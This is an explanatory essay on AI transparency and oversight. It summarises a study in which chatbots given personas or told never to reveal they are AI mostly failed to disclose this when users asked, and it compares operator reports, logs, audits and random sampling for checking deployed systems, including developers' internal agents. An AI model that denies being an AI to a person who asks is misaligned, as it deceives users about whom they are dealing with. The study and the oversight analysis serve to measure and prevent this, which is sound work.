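People can ask a chatbot whether it is one, and researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well this works. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, March 2026) reports their tests of six AI systems in text. The researchers asked each system 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 versions of the instructions that an operator gives a system before a conversation begins. They ran every combination ten times, which produced 7,000 answers per system. Only a clear statement that the system was an AI counted as disclosure, so evasive replies counted as failures. Another AI model sorted the answers, and people checked a sample of its decisions.

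Most of the systems almost always said they were AI when their instructions described a helpful assistant. The exception was EVI, from the company Hume, which did so much less often. When the instructions included a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the disclosure rate fell below 50 per cent for most of the systems. It fell further with instructions to stay in character. With instructions never to say that it was AI, every system disclosed this in fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers.

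Gausen and colleagues then instructed the systems always to disclose when asked, but with contrary instructions also in place, the disclosure rate stayed below 25 per cent. They also tested two of the systems by voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while the results for EVI varied, so a test in one medium does not reliably predict results in the other.

The tests used single questions in English and older models, so current rates may differ. The result about instructions matters more than the exact percentages because the company that deploys a system writes its instructions. The company can change how a phone agent answers a caller who asks whether it is human by adding one sentence. It may also change the answer by accident, since giving a customer-service agent a name and personality can be enough.

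Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to answer this question honestly, whatever the operator's instructions. This would move responsibility from the organisation using the AI, which might want to conceal it, to the developer, which is further removed from the conversation. Tax agencies similarly get wage figures from employers rather than workers. The change wouldn't help people who never think to ask. The EU's rule requires that they be told anyway, but operators can leave out a label when they build the system into a phone line or another company's app.

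Regulators can cheaply check compliance with a rule that requires companies to report AI on their phone lines. An inspector can call 50 companies, ask each agent whether it is human and compare the answers with what the companies reported. The inspector doesn't need the companies' permission, and the rule's definition of AI use doesn't depend on how much weight anyone gives the output.

### Reports, logs, audits and samples

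To find out how a deployed AI system behaves, an overseer can ask its operator, read the software's logs, send in an auditor, or check a sample of the system's outputs.

| Method | What it sees | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by operators | uses and incidents that the operator recognises, including rare ones, with an explanation | whatever the operator overlooks, considers out of scope or prefers not to mention | cheap to require, expensive to read |
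| Automatic logs | when the system ran, what it received and produced, and whether a person overruled it | whether the output was right, and anything done with unlogged software | storage, privacy protection and people to read them |
| Outside audits | how the system performs and how staff use it, if the auditor gets access | changes after the audit, and systems that nobody submits | specialists' time |
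| Sampling of outputs | how common errors are, including in work that nobody flagged | most rare failures, and errors that need missing context to spot | a competent person to judge each item |

Reporting duties also make organisations examine their own systems, which many had evidently not done before they had to fill in an inventory. But the more a report can harm the organisation that files it, the more reason it has to read the rule's definition narrowly, as New York's employers could.

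Logs remove the choice of whether to report, at least for the software they cover. They can also change how staff use the system. Freelancers in Almog's study took less AI advice once an evaluator could see it. The opposite could happen in an organisation that expects staff to follow its software, where a caseworker may overrule the system less if the log shows each time she does, even when she is right. An overseer who uses the logs to study the system should probably tell staff so and keep their names out of the study.

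A log is useful only if it is complete and somebody can interpret it. An inspector can test completeness by comparing the number of entries with a figure that the operator doesn't control, such as the software company's bill. Interpreting the log is harder with a closed commercial tool. *Pramana* (2026) points out that anyone auditing one under Local Law 144 has to reconstruct each candidate's score from the logs afterwards. It proposes that the system record, as it works, each claim it makes about a candidate and the evidence for it.

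An audit can reveal things that a log can't, such as whether recruiters ever look past the top ten names, but its findings depend on what the auditor may see. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules don't settle whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, or what access and evidence the auditor needs. Wright and colleagues add that the employer and its auditor typically can't see the software company's training data. The city's rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but the employer still picks and pays the auditor. The prospect of an audit can push an operator to fix a tool beforehand, but if the operator controls publication, the report may go unposted, as New York's auditors described.

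Random sampling does not depend on the operator's view of what is in scope. In an invented example, a benefits agency uses AI on 100,000 claims a year. The agency gets the amount wrong in 1,000 claims and makes a grave mistake, such as cutting off someone's only income, in another ten. An inspector draws 500 claims at random and spends half an hour on each, taking 250 hours in all. She can expect to find about five wrong amounts, but she has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten grave mistakes.

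With five errors in the sample, she can estimate the year's true total at between about 300 and 2,300. The estimate is imprecise, but aviation has no such figure. If the agency reported only 50 wrong amounts, it caught or admitted at most about a sixth of them. Grave mistakes need a different method, because finding them by chance would take thousands of hours. The people harmed will often complain, so it is better to require organisations to report serious incidents and to let the public report them too.

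Under sampling, unlike with flags and declarations, the agency also gains nothing by calling its software a calculator or saying that a person made the final decision, because every claim has the same chance of being checked. The inspector should draw the sample after the work is done, or the agency could take special care with the claims it knows she will read. Sampling still depends on the agency for a complete list of claims. A payment record would serve, since the agency has to keep one whether or not it admits to using AI.

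Combining the methods takes the least work. An overseer could start with a random sample, which takes hundreds of hours, and audit only the systems whose sample looks bad or doesn't match their operators' reports. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose that if a system's errors fall much more heavily on one group, or lean strongly in one direction, the organisation should have to explain why or disclose more about how the system works. They argue that organisations would have little ground for withholding error rates, because publishing them reveals no trade secrets and doesn't help people to game the system.

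The proposal depends on an overseer who can recognise errors. This is fairly easy with a benefit payment, because the law fixes the amount, but hard with a job application, because nobody learns how the rejected candidate would have done. Overseers of hiring tools may have to settle for comparing selection rates between demographic groups, so complete demographic data and outside audits are more important in hiring than in a benefits office.

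AI developers face the same choices when they monitor AI agents working inside their own companies, where a single firm usually runs the agents, keeps the logs and reads them first. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, so the state depends on each firm's own judgement. Outside reviewers could test that judgement without reading everything, as long as they, not the firm, choose which records to read.
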